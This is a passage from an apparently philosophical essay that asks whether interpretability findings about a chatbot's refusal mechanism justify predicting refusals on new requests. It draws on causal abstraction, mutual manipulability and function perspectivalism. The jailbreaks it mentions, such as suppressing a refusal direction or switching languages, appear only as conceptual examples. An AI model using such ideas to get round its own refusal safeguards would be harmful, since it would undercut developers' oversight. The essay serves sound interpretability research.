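The rough idea is that every layer still contains the whole input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value that any variable in any algorithm should have. After an intervention, the map can translate back into whichever activations will produce the output the algorithm specifies. The result covers interventions whose values come from running other inputs, the kind researchers mostly use.

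The network and the algorithm still have to give the same answers on the task. But a match between them no longer distinguishes one way of reaching those answers from another, which causal organization was supposed to do. If the task consists only of the tested inputs, a network that meets the assumptions will match algorithms that give different answers from one another on every new input.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be found in practice by training some. They first used a network with three layers of 16 units each, which had learned the hierarchical equality task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the match with the obvious procedure became much worse in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. This could reasonably have been taken as evidence of where the network does each step. With non-linear maps, the match was close to perfect in every layer, so the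 apparent evidence disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

They also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the task of naming Mary as the person John gives a drink to. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly.

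The largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training. But the match under a powerful non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training began. Under a linear map, the match improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

An untrained network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover these results. The maps had presumably learned the task themselves, so a perfect score could reflect the trained map instead of the network being studied.

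The experiments also show that the problem has limits. In the equality task, one algorithm copies the first shape and then computes the answer in one step. It scored only about 50 percent under every map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps weren't powerful enough to find the match. So even when a perfect map exists, training may not find it.

When they trained the map for the language models on one set of names and tested it on another, the match failed. This matters most for the same-mechanism inference, because a map that works only for the names it was fitted to gives no reason to expect the model to give the algorithm's answer for other names. In their other experiments, though, the learned maps did carry over to unseen test examples, so testing on new examples doesn't always expose an uninformative map. Whether it does depends on how the new examples differ from the old ones.

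The theorem doesn't hold if researchers may use only linear maps. The Pythia results give some reason to accept this restriction, since the linear match followed what the model had learned. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear maps would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. The restriction would also still allow the direction $s - h$ in network Q, because that direction is linear.

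Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and say they can't formally justify their own preference for the linear results. Repeating the search on an untrained network is a useful precaution. If the match is just as good there, it isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

A researcher could also choose whichever restriction gives the best predictions on new inputs. This is a legitimate way to choose a method, as long as she then uses the method on further inputs whose outputs she hasn't seen. If she adjusts the map after each failure until the match returns, she will never find that the mechanism has changed.

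### Several descriptions that fit equally well

Powerful maps aren't the only problem. As Sutter and colleagues note, Méloux and colleagues had already found that several algorithms can fit the same network. A researcher can find a circuit first and then work out what it computes, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. Each approach has two steps, and Méloux and colleagues found more than one answer at all four. For example, one circuit could have several interpretations, and a single algorithm could match a network in different places.

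One circuit can have several interpretations that fit the tested inputs perfectly. On those inputs, $h$ is 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1), so a researcher could say that it detects whether both inputs are 1, whether at least one is, whether $x_1$ is, or whether $x_2$ is. But on (1,0) these four descriptions predict 0, 1, 1 and 0, respectively, and on (0,1) they predict 0, 1, 0 and 1.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have lets them predict and control the network. This is reasonable when the rival explanations lead to the same predictions for every input that matters. But if two of them lead to different predictions for a new input, researchers can't choose between those predictions just by assuming that the same mechanism is at work.

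More tests of the same sort wouldn't necessarily help. Joshi and colleagues say the available evidence determines a *class* of explanations that nobody can tell apart without trying something new. Suppose a model processes many texts, and their topic changes whenever their sentiment does. Researchers might find a quantity inside the model that changes with both, but they couldn't tell whether it represents sentiment or topic. They would need texts in which one changes and the other doesn't.

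The LessWrong forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that this is a problem for causal abstraction itself. It describes a causal model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output. A simpler model that treats the other input as the cause can still qualify as an abstraction, even though its predictions are correct only while the inputs stay equal. The post claims that the definition given by Geiger and colleagues has the same problem.

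Network R illustrates the difficulty. Its output equals $x_1$ on all four inputs, regardless of $x_2$. Yet a model in which the output depends only on $x_2$ fits both tested inputs.

One commenter replied that any causal model needs assumptions about its inputs. Given any network and any finite set of inputs, someone can construct another network that behaves the same on that set but differently on one extra input. The post's author agreed and wasn't surprised. R is related to P in this way, so the inactive-part problem extends beyond this example. No set of tests can rule out every such network unless researchers assume something about what networks are like.

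Another commenter suggested that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold, such as "$x_1 = x_2$". An explanation could then describe what a network typically does, even if someone can construct unusual inputs for which the explanation fails. The author replied that adding the condition would make the explanation's predictions correct, but wouldn't make it a good account of how the network works, even on inputs that meet the condition.

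The author seems right about explanation. But stating the condition helps someone who only wants to predict, because she can check whether a new input satisfies $x_1 = x_2$ without running the network. She still gets no prediction for (1,0). Such a condition is also much harder to write for a chatbot. The developers would have to say what their 500 test requests have in common that a successful jailbreak lacks, and if they could do that, they could probably block the jailbreak.

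### Which division into parts is correct?

Each of these tests starts from a choice of parts. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, the philosopher L. R. Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists haven't said what makes one division into parts better than another.

Franklin-Hall's example is a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitters when it is exposed to them. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitters open channels in the membrane, sodium ions rush in, and a wave of electrical change travels along the cell. At the far end, calcium enters and small sacs release neurotransmitters. She then imagines a rival account that divides the neuron into four large parts. Exposure to neurotransmitters changes the state of the first quarter, which changes the second, and so on until the last quarter releases neurotransmitters.

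The rival account is true, describes organized parts that affect one another, and links the input to the output. But it seems to explain almost nothing, and the usual requirements on parts don't exclude it. The philosopher Carl Craver has proposed that a real part should exist under normal conditions, and that researchers should be able to detect it by several independent methods and use it to change other things. Quarter-neurons meet these requirements and also pass mutual manipulability, Craver's test of relevance.

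Woodward's modularity doesn't exclude them either, since someone could damage one quarter of a neuron and leave the other three working as before. Modularity is even easier to satisfy in an artificial network, where researchers can overwrite any weight without changing the others. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, the backup heads behaved differently, but only because their inputs had changed. They were still following the same rules, since their weights were the same. Modularity therefore allows a neuron, a head or an arbitrary group of heads to count as a part.

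Craver also requires a part to have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall considers this the most promising idea, but says it needs a standard for how stable the properties must be. Quarter-neurons qualify if a little stability is enough. But if researchers must choose the most stable parts available, they will end up with the particles of basic physics, because even proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. She tries a compromise, in which a part's relevant properties must be stable across at least the conditions in which the whole system's behavior is stable. She concludes that quarter-neurons pass this test too, because only the properties that help transmit the signal have to be stable.

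The compromise would also bring back the circularity that causal organization was meant to remove. To apply the compromise, a researcher has to know the conditions in which the behavior is stable. If she already knew that these included the new input, she wouldn't need to infer the behavior from the mechanism being the same.

Franklin-Hall's objection is about explanation, and a bad explanation can still predict well. Someone who knows only about the four quarters can correctly predict that a healthy neuron will release neurotransmitters tomorrow. But she can't predict what happens if a drug blocks the sodium channels, because her account leaves them out. A division is useful for extrapolation if its parts are the things that will change, or stay the same, in the new case. So the useful division depends partly on what an investigator wants to predict.

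Simon's near-decomposability improves on modularity because it gives a reason to prefer some boundaries over others: it favors those where interactions are weak. A cut through the middle of a neuron is a poor boundary because it severs interactions as strong as those on either side of it. But this criterion helps only if a system has weak connections to cut along. Neural networks may lack them, since in many layers every neuron receives signals from every neuron in the previous layer, and several features can share the same neurons.

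The strength of an interaction can also depend on the inputs. On the tested inputs, $g$ has no effect on R's output, so a researcher who grouped parts by how strongly they interact in the tests would leave $g$ out. Someone who mapped the rooms in Simon's building while a door was shut could likewise mistake the door for part of the wall.

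## Does mutual manipulability settle which parts belong to a mechanism?

Researchers can't use mutual manipulability to decide how to divide a system into parts, since even Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons satisfy it. But once they have a list of candidate parts, they can use it to decide which ones are constitutively relevant to a phenomenon, meaning which ones belong to its mechanism. Developers need to know which parts belong to the refusal mechanism before they can check whether it is at work on a new request.

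### Craver's three conditions

Craver proposed the test in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A part's activity is relevant to what a system does if

1. the part lies within the system,
2. some change to the part's activity changes what the system does, and
3. some change to what the system does changes the part's activity.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) requires conditions 2 and 3 to hold "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation". An investigator therefore has to specify the relevant conditions before applying the test. For a neural network, these include the range of inputs.

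One of Craver's cases is spatial memory. Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, describe it as a rat navigating a water maze while its hippocampus, a brain region, generates maps of the space. The hippocampus lies within the rat, so it meets condition 1. To test condition 2, researchers can damage the hippocampus and see whether the rat gets lost. To test condition 3, they can put the rat in the maze and record whether cells in the hippocampus become active. Craver calls an experiment "bottom-up" if it changes a part and measures the whole, and "top-down" if it activates the whole and measures a part.

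Craver requires both kinds of experiment because each can mislead on its own. A top-down experiment also picks up side effects. When a person does a mental task, blood flow increases in parts of the brain, but Craver points out that preventing the increase would not stop the person from doing the task. A bottom-up experiment also picks up background conditions. In one of his examples, a person is completing words from their first few letters. Stopping the person's heart would end the task, but the heart presumably beats much the same whether or not the person is doing it.

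Interpretability researchers run both kinds of experiment. In GPT-2 small, they can ablate a head and measure the score for "Mary", which is bottom-up, or change the sentence and record the head's activity, which is top-down. For example, they can use a sentence with three different names, so that there is no repeated name for the heads that normally detect one. Activation patching combines the two kinds of experiment.

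### When only one direction works

Craver offers the three conditions as sufficient for relevance. He has a separate rule for irrelevance, which requires that changes have no effect in *either* direction. Suppose that a candidate lies within the system. Let $U$ mean that changing the part changes the whole, $D$ that changing the whole changes the part, and $C$ that the part is relevant. His rules are then

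$$(U \wedge D) \rightarrow C, \qquad (\neg U \wedge \neg D) \rightarrow \neg C.$$

Neither rule applies if just one of $U$ and $D$ is true. Craver and colleagues say that relevance is then indeterminate.

Many readers have interpreted the test more strictly. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, state it with "if, and only if", so a part that fails in one direction is irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that Craver uses it this way too. For example, blood flow responds to the task but doesn't affect performance, so $D$ is true and $U$ is false. The official rules leave this case undecided, yet Craver treats blood flow as irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini add that Craver aims in his book to say which explanations mention *all and only* the relevant parts,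 which requires a test that excludes the parts that fail it.

They are right about how Craver uses the test, but the strict version would exclude parts that plainly belong. Craver and colleagues give two examples. A person has two kidneys, and either can regulate the concentration of the blood. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, so the removal has no visible effect. Similarly, the name movers in GPT-2 small have backups.

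The other example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedals' axle turns. Pedaling can't move the bicycle without it, but pedaling doesn't change the bracket, and stimulating the bracket doesn't drive the bicycle forward. A network's weights are similar. The model can't work without them, but no prompt changes them, so top-down experiments can pick out activations but not weights.

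This matters for circuits because proposing a circuit means claiming that some components belong to the mechanism and the rest don't. Wang and colleagues excluded most of GPT-2 small's attention heads from their circuit, largely on bottom-up evidence. Some of the excluded heads may well respond when the names in the sentence change. Craver's official rules don't settle whether such a head belongs to the mechanism, so they don't support the claim that the circuit is complete.

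### Can changing the whole change a part?

Condition 3 seems to make a whole act on its own parts. Craver understands "change" in terms of Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if someone could change the second by intervening on the first. If researchers can change the hippocampus's activity by intervening on the rat's navigation, the navigation apparently causes that activity. But the activity is part of the navigation. The philosopher David Lewis argued that causes must be distinct from their effects, so saying a whole sentence, for example, doesn't cause the speaker to say its first half.

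Romero (2015), in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, presents this as a conflict among Woodward's theory, Craver's test, and the arguments against causation between levels. If the conflict is real, at most two of them can be right, but Romero thinks it is only apparent. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, had already suggested a way to resolve it. They hold that what looks like a whole acting on a part is a combination of ordinary causation between things at the same level and the relation of a part to its whole. When a user types a harmful request, the text causes certain activations, which cause others in later layers. Together, this activity makes up the model's processing of the request, so the processing isn't an extra cause of the activations.

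Baumgartner and Gebharter make a more technical version of the objection. Woodward says that showing one thing causes another requires an intervention that affects the second only through the first. A doctor testing whether a drug cures headaches shouldn't give it with a massage, because the massage might be what helps. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that no one can intervene on a whole in this way to test its effect on its parts. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure inside them drops, and the tissue collapses. The folding can't change unless something in the cells changes too, so whatever makes the plant fold also acts on its cells directly. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed" because it affects more than the one thing it is meant to change.

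So condition 3 requires an impossible experiment if Craver means it literally. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that the test, combined with Woodward's original theory, implies either that nothing is constitutively relevant to anything or that constitutive relevance is a kind of causation. Most new mechanists would reject both.

The objection is easy to see in a neural network. Nobody can switch a chatbot's overall behavior from complying to refusing while leaving every activation unchanged. Researchers instead type a different request and watch the effects spread through the layers. This is a good experiment, but it intervenes on the input, not the overall behavior.

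In 2012 the philosopher Bert Leuridan pointed out a problem with condition 1. If "the system" means the collection of parts involved in the phenomenon, then condition 1 requires a relevant part to be one of the relevant parts. An investigator couldn't apply it without already knowing which parts are relevant. She could instead take the system to be a familiar object, such as the rat or the network. Condition 1 is then no longer circular, but it may exclude parts that belong to the mechanism. The mechanism for muscle contraction, for instance, includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fiber. Similarly, an AI agent might write notes to a file and read them back before it answers. The file is outside the network, but it may affect the answer as much as any attention head does.

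### Relevance as causal betweenness

Craver, Glennan and Povich accept much of this criticism and revise the test. They stop treating the phenomenon as something a whole object does and treat it instead as a process that runs from an input, $\psi_{\text{in}}$, to an output, $\psi_{\text{out}}$. A part is relevant if its activity, $\varphi$, lies causally between them:

$$\psi_{\text{in}} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \varphi \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \psi_{\text{out}}$$

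Harinen (2014) had proposed a similar view in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*. On this account, a top-down experiment intervenes on the input, so no one needs to intervene on the whole. Condition 1 also becomes unnecessary, and Craver and colleagues drop it.

Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps it on the head. The tap is the input and the backward movement is the output. To show that a certain touch-sensitive neuron lies between them, researchers need three experimental results:

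- When they tap the worm while preventing the neuron from firing, the worm doesn't back up normally.
- When they stimulate the neuron themselves, the worm backs up.
- When they tap the worm and it backs up, the neuron fires.

The researchers also have to check that the neuron does the same thing in all three experiments. Suppose a tap makes the neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, but the researchers stimulate it with a steady 80 pulses a second. They might call both "activation", but the steady pulses could move the worm by a route that taps never use. Craver and colleagues therefore add a matching condition, which requires the activity to be of the same kind in every experiment and to fall within overlapping ranges.

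Baumgartner and Casini use an example to show why ranges matter. Suppose a drug lowers testosterone, and hair grows when testosterone falls below a certain level. If the drug can't lower it that far, it will never make hair grow, even though both causal claims are true. Interpretability researchers can make the corresponding mistake by adding the refusal direction to a model's activations more strongly than any request would. If the model then refuses, they have shown that the direction can cause refusals at that strength, but not that it causes the refusals users see. Activation patching is safer in this respect because the inserted values come from real inputs.

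Craver and colleagues define relevance as causal betweenness and treat the three experiments plus matching as evidence of it. This lets them explain why the experiments miss some parts. Each kidney lies between the input and the output even though removing one has no visible effect. Taken literally, the second experiment would also miss parts that work against the output. For example, two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score for the right name, so stimulating one of them doesn't produce that name. But those heads receive information from the sentence and affect the answer, so they lie causally between the two.

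### Doubts about betweenness

Baumgartner and Casini object that the revision reduces constitutive relevance to ordinary causation. If the phenomenon is the relation between taps and movements, then tapping the worm doesn't change the phenomenon. To change it, someone would have to rewire the worm to respond differently to taps. Likewise, sending a chatbot another request doesn't change its tendency to refuse harmful ones, though retraining it might. The top-down experiment therefore shows only that the input affects the part. Combined with the bottom-up experiments, it provides evidence of ordinary causes leading from input to output, but not of a special relation between a whole and its parts.

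This is a serious loss for philosophers who wanted constitution to differ from causation, but it matters less to interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know which attention heads carry information from the prompt to the answer.

They have more reason to worry about another of Baumgartner and Casini's examples, in which a part passes all three experiments and the matching condition although nothing ever passes through it. The input can reach the output by way of a part $\Phi$ or a part $\Omega$, and everything depends on the background context:

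| Context | Does the input affect $\Phi$? | Does $\Phi$ affect the output? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, $\Phi$ is always on | Yes, if $\Omega$ is on |
| 2 | No, $\Phi$ is always off | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

A researcher could block $\Phi$ in context 1, stimulate it in context 2 and record it in context 3. Each experiment would succeed, but the input does not affect the output through $\Phi$ in any context.

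Something similar could happen in a language model, where the rest of the prompt is part of the context. A head might respond to harmful content only when the request is in English, and influence refusal only when the request is in another language and asks for computer code. Researchers who recorded the head on the first kind of request and ablated it on the second would wrongly conclude that it belongs to the refusal mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini recommend holding the context fixed, blocking the other route, and checking whether changes to the input still change the output. Path patching comes close to this if the two sentences differ only in the respect under study.

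They also doubt that the bicycle's bracket lies causally between pedaling and moving, since pedaling doesn't affect it. If every steady condition the process needs counted as a part, gravity and a moderate temperature would count too. The obvious way to include the bracket and exclude gravity is to require that the mechanism's parts also be parts of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues gave up that requirement.

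Other philosophers have tried to define relevance without betweenness. On regularity accounts, a part is relevant if it is a necessary member of some group of factors that together suffice for the phenomenon. Each kidney then qualifies as a member of a different group. Baumgartner and Casini prefer an abductive account, which infers constitution as the best explanation of the evidence. Their account makes use of fat-handedness. A set of parts makes up the mechanism if no one could change the phenomenon without changing something in the set, and if the set contains nothing superfluous. Şerban and Holm's *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* discusses this proposal as an alternative to Craver's. Researchers can support such a claim only by trying many ways of changing the phenomenon and failing to find an exception, and one they haven't tried might still turn out to be an exception.

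### Does $g$ belong to network R's mechanism?

Network R outputs $h + g$, and the researcher has tested it only on (0,0) and (1,1), where the unit $g$ stays off. The mutual manipulability test gives different results depending on whether she considers only those two inputs or all four.

| Experiment on $g$ | Tested inputs only | All four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Set $g$ to 0 | No effect | On (1,0), the output falls from 1 to 0 |
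| Set $g$ to 1 | On (0,0), the output rises from 0 to 1 | Same |
| Change the input | $g$ stays at 0 | $g$ rises to 1 on (1,0) |
| Compare the values of $g$ | No input produces the value 1 that she inserted | (1,0) produces it |

$g$ passes the test over all four inputs. Changing the input from (0,0) to (1,0) switches $g$ on and raises the output, and switching $g$ off again removes that increase.

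Over the tested inputs, $g$ fails condition 3. It passes condition 2, but only because she can force it to a value it never takes on those inputs. Its relevance is therefore indeterminate by Craver's official rules. It also fails the matching condition, but that doesn't prove it irrelevant, because passing the revised test is sufficient but not necessary for relevance.

Causal betweenness gives a clearer answer. On (0,0) and (1,1), the input does not influence the output through $g$, so $g$ is not part of the mechanism for R's answers to those inputs. Kaiser would presumably agree, because she holds that a component must take part in some activity at least once while the mechanism runs. She allows passive involvement, and a part can contribute by staying as it is, as some ion channels do by staying open. But removing $g$ changes neither tested answer, so $g$ isn't contributing in that way.

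So whether $g$ belongs to the mechanism depends on the input domain of the phenomenon, and the same is true of $h$. Suppose another researcher studies R only on (0,0) and (1,0). R's answers are again 0 and 1, but now $h$ stays off and the answer depends on $g$ instead. This researcher reports that the mechanism contains $g$ and not $h$, while the first reported the reverse. Both are right about the phenomenon they studied, and someone who studies all four inputs will include both units.

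Even over all four inputs, $g$ is active on only one. Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular events, such as one tap and the movement that follows it, and they say that extending it to types of events needs further work. The same-mechanism inference concerns a type, because it treats many runs of a network as cases of one mechanism. It therefore requires deciding whether a part that works on only some of those runs belongs to the mechanism on all of them. If it does, R uses the same mechanism on (1,1) and (1,0), even though different units produce the two answers, and if it doesn't, R uses two mechanisms.

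Relevance still isn't a matter of opinion, because once researchers have fixed the inputs, the output to measure and the list of candidate parts, the network determines how the experiments come out. For example, ablating $g$ on (1,1) changes nothing, even if a researcher hoped it would. Mutual manipulability, with the matching condition and a fixed context, is a good way to find out which parts connect the chosen inputs to the output, as long as researchers don't treat a failed test as proof of irrelevance.

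But mutual manipulability can't show that a phenomenon extends to inputs outside the chosen domain. Over the tested inputs, the unit $h$ passes the same experiments with the same results in networks P and R, yet the networks give different answers on the untested input (1,0).

A researcher could reveal $g$ by extending the experiments to (1,0). But a top-down experiment includes measuring the output, so she would no longer be predicting R's answer.

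## Does it matter that functions depend on what the investigator wants explained?

Whether the unit $g$ belongs to network R's mechanism depends on the inputs for which a researcher wants to explain R's behavior. Some philosophers of science think that all mechanisms depend in a similar way on what an investigator wants to explain, and that this does little harm. On this view, called perspectivalism about function, a part's function is what it contributes to the behavior an investigator has chosen to explain, so one part can have different functions for different investigators. Perspectivalists can reply to the charge of circularity that choosing a behavior to explain doesn't determine which parts produce it.

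### What a part contributes to a larger system

The view goes back to a 1975 paper by the philosopher Robert Cummins. Biologists say that the heart's function is to pump blood, although the heart also makes a thumping sound. Cummins explained the difference by looking at the system that contains the heart. In Craver's summary (*Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*), a part's function is a capacity that appears in an explanation of some capacity of the containing system. The circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste around the body. The heart's capacity to pump helps to explain this, but its capacity to thump doesn't. Someone who wants to explain how a doctor can check a heartbeat with a stethoscope, however, would need to mention the thump.

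Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, extends this idea to mechanisms. His main example is the NMDA receptor, a protein in the membranes of some neurons. It lets calcium into the cell when the neurotransmitter glutamate binds to it while the cell is already electrically excited. The excitation drives out magnesium ions that otherwise block the receptor's channel. The calcium helps to strengthen the connection between two neurons, which many neuroscientists think helps the hippocampus to form its maps of space.

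Each step in this series gives neuroscientists a reason to care about the one before it, but the series has to stop somewhere. Craver calls the last step the "topping-off" point and says that the investigator's interests determine it. Someone who studies spatial memory stops at navigation. Other researchers start from the same receptor and stop at drug addiction, chronic pain or Huntington's disease, and the receptor has a different function in each of their explanations. They may even divide the brain into different parts. *Functions and Mechanisms* calls functional description "ineliminably perspectival".

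The investigator chooses which behavior to explain, but Craver insists that three things remain matters of fact: whether the system exhibits that behavior, whether a given part exists, and whether that part is relevant to the behavior. A researcher can decide to explain how a chatbot refuses harmful requests, but she has to find out whether a particular attention head contributes to the refusals, and she may be wrong.

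This is a good answer to the objection that Glennan's Law makes discoveries about mechanisms empty. It does less to support the same-mechanism inference, which is supposed to show that a behavior extends to new inputs. Suppose the researcher chooses "refuses harmful requests in general" as her phenomenon. By Craver's standard, whether the chatbot has that capacity is an empirical question, and 500 refusals in a test set aren't enough to settle it. She still has to give a reason to believe her conclusion, even though her choice of phenomenon hasn't made it true by definition.

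Craver also offers a way to tell an informative functional label from an uninformative one. Popular accounts call dopamine a "happiness neurotransmitter", which leaves out almost everything about how dopamine affects mood. The word "neurotransmitter" on its own is much more informative, because textbooks list tests that a chemical must pass to count as one. For example, the sending cell must make and release the chemical, something must clear it away afterward, and drugs that block its receptors must block its effect. These tests show how the chemical fits with the rest of the synapse.

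Labels in interpretability vary in the same way. "Name mover" is a fairly good one, since Wang and colleagues found what those heads attend to, what they copy, and which earlier heads influence them. "Refusal direction" is less informative if the only evidence for it is that adding the direction causes refusals and ablating it prevents them. A researcher can predict more from a label like "name mover" because it gives her more places to check whether anything has changed.

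### Can a mechanism fail to do what it is for?

Craver says that when neuroscientists describe the NMDA receptor as working from a beginning to an end, the end is what they think the receptor is supposed to do, not necessarily what it always does. Even a healthy receptor sometimes stays shut in conditions where it would normally open, because its molecules move partly at random.

If "the refusal mechanism" likewise means the parts that are supposed to produce refusals, saying that it is active on request 501 doesn't imply that the model will refuse. The same-mechanism inference then isn't circular, but the premise supports only the conclusion that the model is *supposed* to refuse, which its developers already knew.

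Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, wants to base "supposed to" on something firmer than an investigator's interests. He describes a sense of "mechanism" in which a system is a mechanism for an activity only if that activity is its function. A dolphin's fin can get the dolphin tangled in a net, but biologists don't usually call the fin a mechanism for getting tangled. A toilet with a corroded plug is still a mechanism for disposing of waste, even though it can't do so. In this sense, there are no mechanisms for diseases. Myasthenia gravis, for example, causes paralysis by disrupting certain receptors in the muscles. Garson says that these receptors are mechanisms for contracting muscles, and that paralysis results when something stops them from working.

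Garson allows functions that come from natural selection, from a trait's current contribution to survival and reproduction or, in artifacts, from design. He excludes Cummins's and Craver's accounts, which put almost no limits on what an investigator may choose to explain. Suppose aliens wanted to kill everyone on Earth with a gas that enters the blood through the lungs. On these accounts, the function of human lungs relative to the aliens' interests would be to deliver poison. Garson finds this hard to accept. He adds that even toxicologists who study how to kill pests describe poisons as disrupting the animals' normal functions, not as helping the animals' bodies do what they are for.

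Craver has several reasons for the more permissive view. Many neuroscientists describe the mechanisms of cell death or the progression of Alzheimer's disease without thinking that either is good for anyone. Biologists call some genes oncogenes because of their role in cancer, though such genes probably survived in spite of that role. If only past selection gave a trait its function, the first NMDA receptor would have had none. Craver also denies that a history of selection can show how something *ought* to behave, since it is only a record of what caused what.

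Garson replies that when biologists write of a "mechanism for" a disease, they often mean a normal mechanism that the disease has disrupted or taken over. He grants that there are probably real exceptions, and he presents his account as one useful sense of the word among several. So the two philosophers disagree more about how to describe what happens in diseased bodies than about what happens in them.

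Garson's practical argument is more helpful for predicting behavior. A body can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right, so he recommends learning how it goes right and treating diseases as disruptions of that. Several birth defects occur when the neural tube, from which the brain and spinal cord develop, doesn't fold properly in the embryo. A researcher might know that anencephaly, in which much of the brain is missing, occurs when the front end of the tube doesn't fold. If she thinks of this as a broken mechanism, she will naturally ask what happens when the other end doesn't fold, and could predict spina bifida.

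Researchers could study jailbreaks in the same way. If one jailbreak works by suppressing the refusal direction, they can look for other points where something could interrupt the same process. This is a good way to predict failures, but the chatbot's developers hoped to use the mechanism to rule them out.

It is also unclear which mechanism a jailbreak breaks. Developers train chatbots to be helpful as well as to refuse, so when a jailbreak succeeds, the components that make the model helpful may be working just as training shaped them. Garson discusses a similar case in cancer, where some tumors resist treatment by changing the proteins they produce. He says that this has a function for the tumor but not for the patient, whereas in the chatbot, helping and refusing are both functions of the same model.

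### Could training play the part of selection?

If a network's history fixed the functions of its parts, researchers would no longer be free to choose them. Networks don't evolve as animals do, but training might take the place of evolution. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, note that Garson's more general 2017 theory counts learning and technological design as selective processes that can give something a function. On that theory, one could readily say that training gave the refusal components the function of producing refusals. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its score, so the components are there partly because of what they did on the training examples.

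One could object that evolution favors some organisms over others, while training usually adjusts a single network in small steps. Whether training counts as selection depends on whether a theory of function requires competing variants.

Even if training does count, we can't predict from it what the model will do with request 501. Suppose every harmful request in the training data was in English. The refusal components survived because they produced refusals of requests that were both harmful and in English. Their function might be to produce refusals of harmful requests, or only of harmful requests in English. The training history fits both descriptions equally well, but only the first covers a harmful request in Portuguese. To choose between them, someone has to specify an input domain, and the appeal to history was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

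Lubana and colleagues' image classifiers had a similar history. Training rewarded them whether they relied on the object or on the added box, so that history doesn't show which of the two it was their function to recognize.

### How much else depends on the choice?

Dewhurst and Isaac argue that perspectivalists can't confine the effects of an investigator's choice to functions. Craver and many other new mechanists also believe that mechanisms really have levels. Muscle cells are parts of the heart, for example, and the heart is part of the circulatory system. Most of these philosophers add that causes act only within a level, and that things at different levels are related only as part and whole. (Craver and Bechtel used this idea to explain away top-down causation.)

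These beliefs don't fit well with perspectivalism. When an investigator assigns a function to a part, she picks out some of its causal interactions as the ones that matter. If things that interact must be at the same level, her choice helps determine which things are at the same level. Another investigator who assigns the parts different functions may end up with different levels for the same system.

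Dewhurst and Isaac's example again comes from the brain. Neurons usually interact at synapses, where one neuron releases a chemical that affects the next. Two neurons that interact like this are at the same level. But a group of neurons firing together can also produce an electromagnetic field that alters the timing of another neuron's firing. Neuroscientists call this ephaptic coupling. In one study, researchers cut through slices of hippocampus so that no signal could cross the gap through synapses, and slow waves of activity still spread from one side to the other.

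The field depends on the coordinated activity of the whole group, so it is at a higher level than the neurons that produce it. But the field also affects a single neuron, N, so N must be at the same level as the field. If M, a neuron in the group, also has a synapse with N, then someone who studies synapses will put M and N at the same level, while someone who studies fields will put N above M.

Dewhurst and Isaac state the rule that this breaks. Let $F_x$ be the "family" of $x$, meaning everything that a chain of part-whole relations links to it. Let $[x]$ be its "peer group", meaning everything that a chain of causal interactions links to it. Anyone who thinks that levels are real has to accept that, within a given system,

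$$\forall x\,\big(F_x \cap [x] = \varnothing\big),$$

so that nothing is in both the family and the peer group of the same thing. But M helps to make up the field, which puts it in the field's family. The field also interacts with N, and N interacts with M, which puts M in the field's peer group as well.

A philosopher who believes in real functions could reply that evolution selected for synaptic firing and not for ephaptic coupling, so only synaptic firing determines the brain's real levels. A perspectivalist can't give this reply, because she thinks no function is more real than another. Dewhurst and Isaac disagree about what to do next, with one giving up on real levels and the other hoping to find real functions after all.

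Language models contain something loosely similar to the field. Many repeatedly rescale each activation according to how spread out all the activations at that position are, so a quantity that depends on the whole group affects every member. But the same-mechanism inference requires that the same parts affect one another in the same ways, not that anyone rank these things by level. Dewhurst and Isaac say that their argument gives no reason to doubt that parts and their interactions are real.

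Lee and Dewhurst (2021), in *The mechanistic stance*, also think that some kinds of dependence on an investigator are much more serious than others. They consider the choice of a phenomenon mild, because once someone has chosen it, each part's function is perfectly objective. The dependence of levels on functions is the most controversial kind. The choice of which patterns to look for falls between the two. They say that a set of data contains a pattern if some description shorter than the data can reproduce the data. This makes patterns objective, although investigators notice only those that their tools and habits of thought allow.

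An objective pattern can still be a poor guide to a new case. "The model refused every time" is a very short description of 500 test results, so the pattern is real by this standard, but those results don't include the model's response to request 501.

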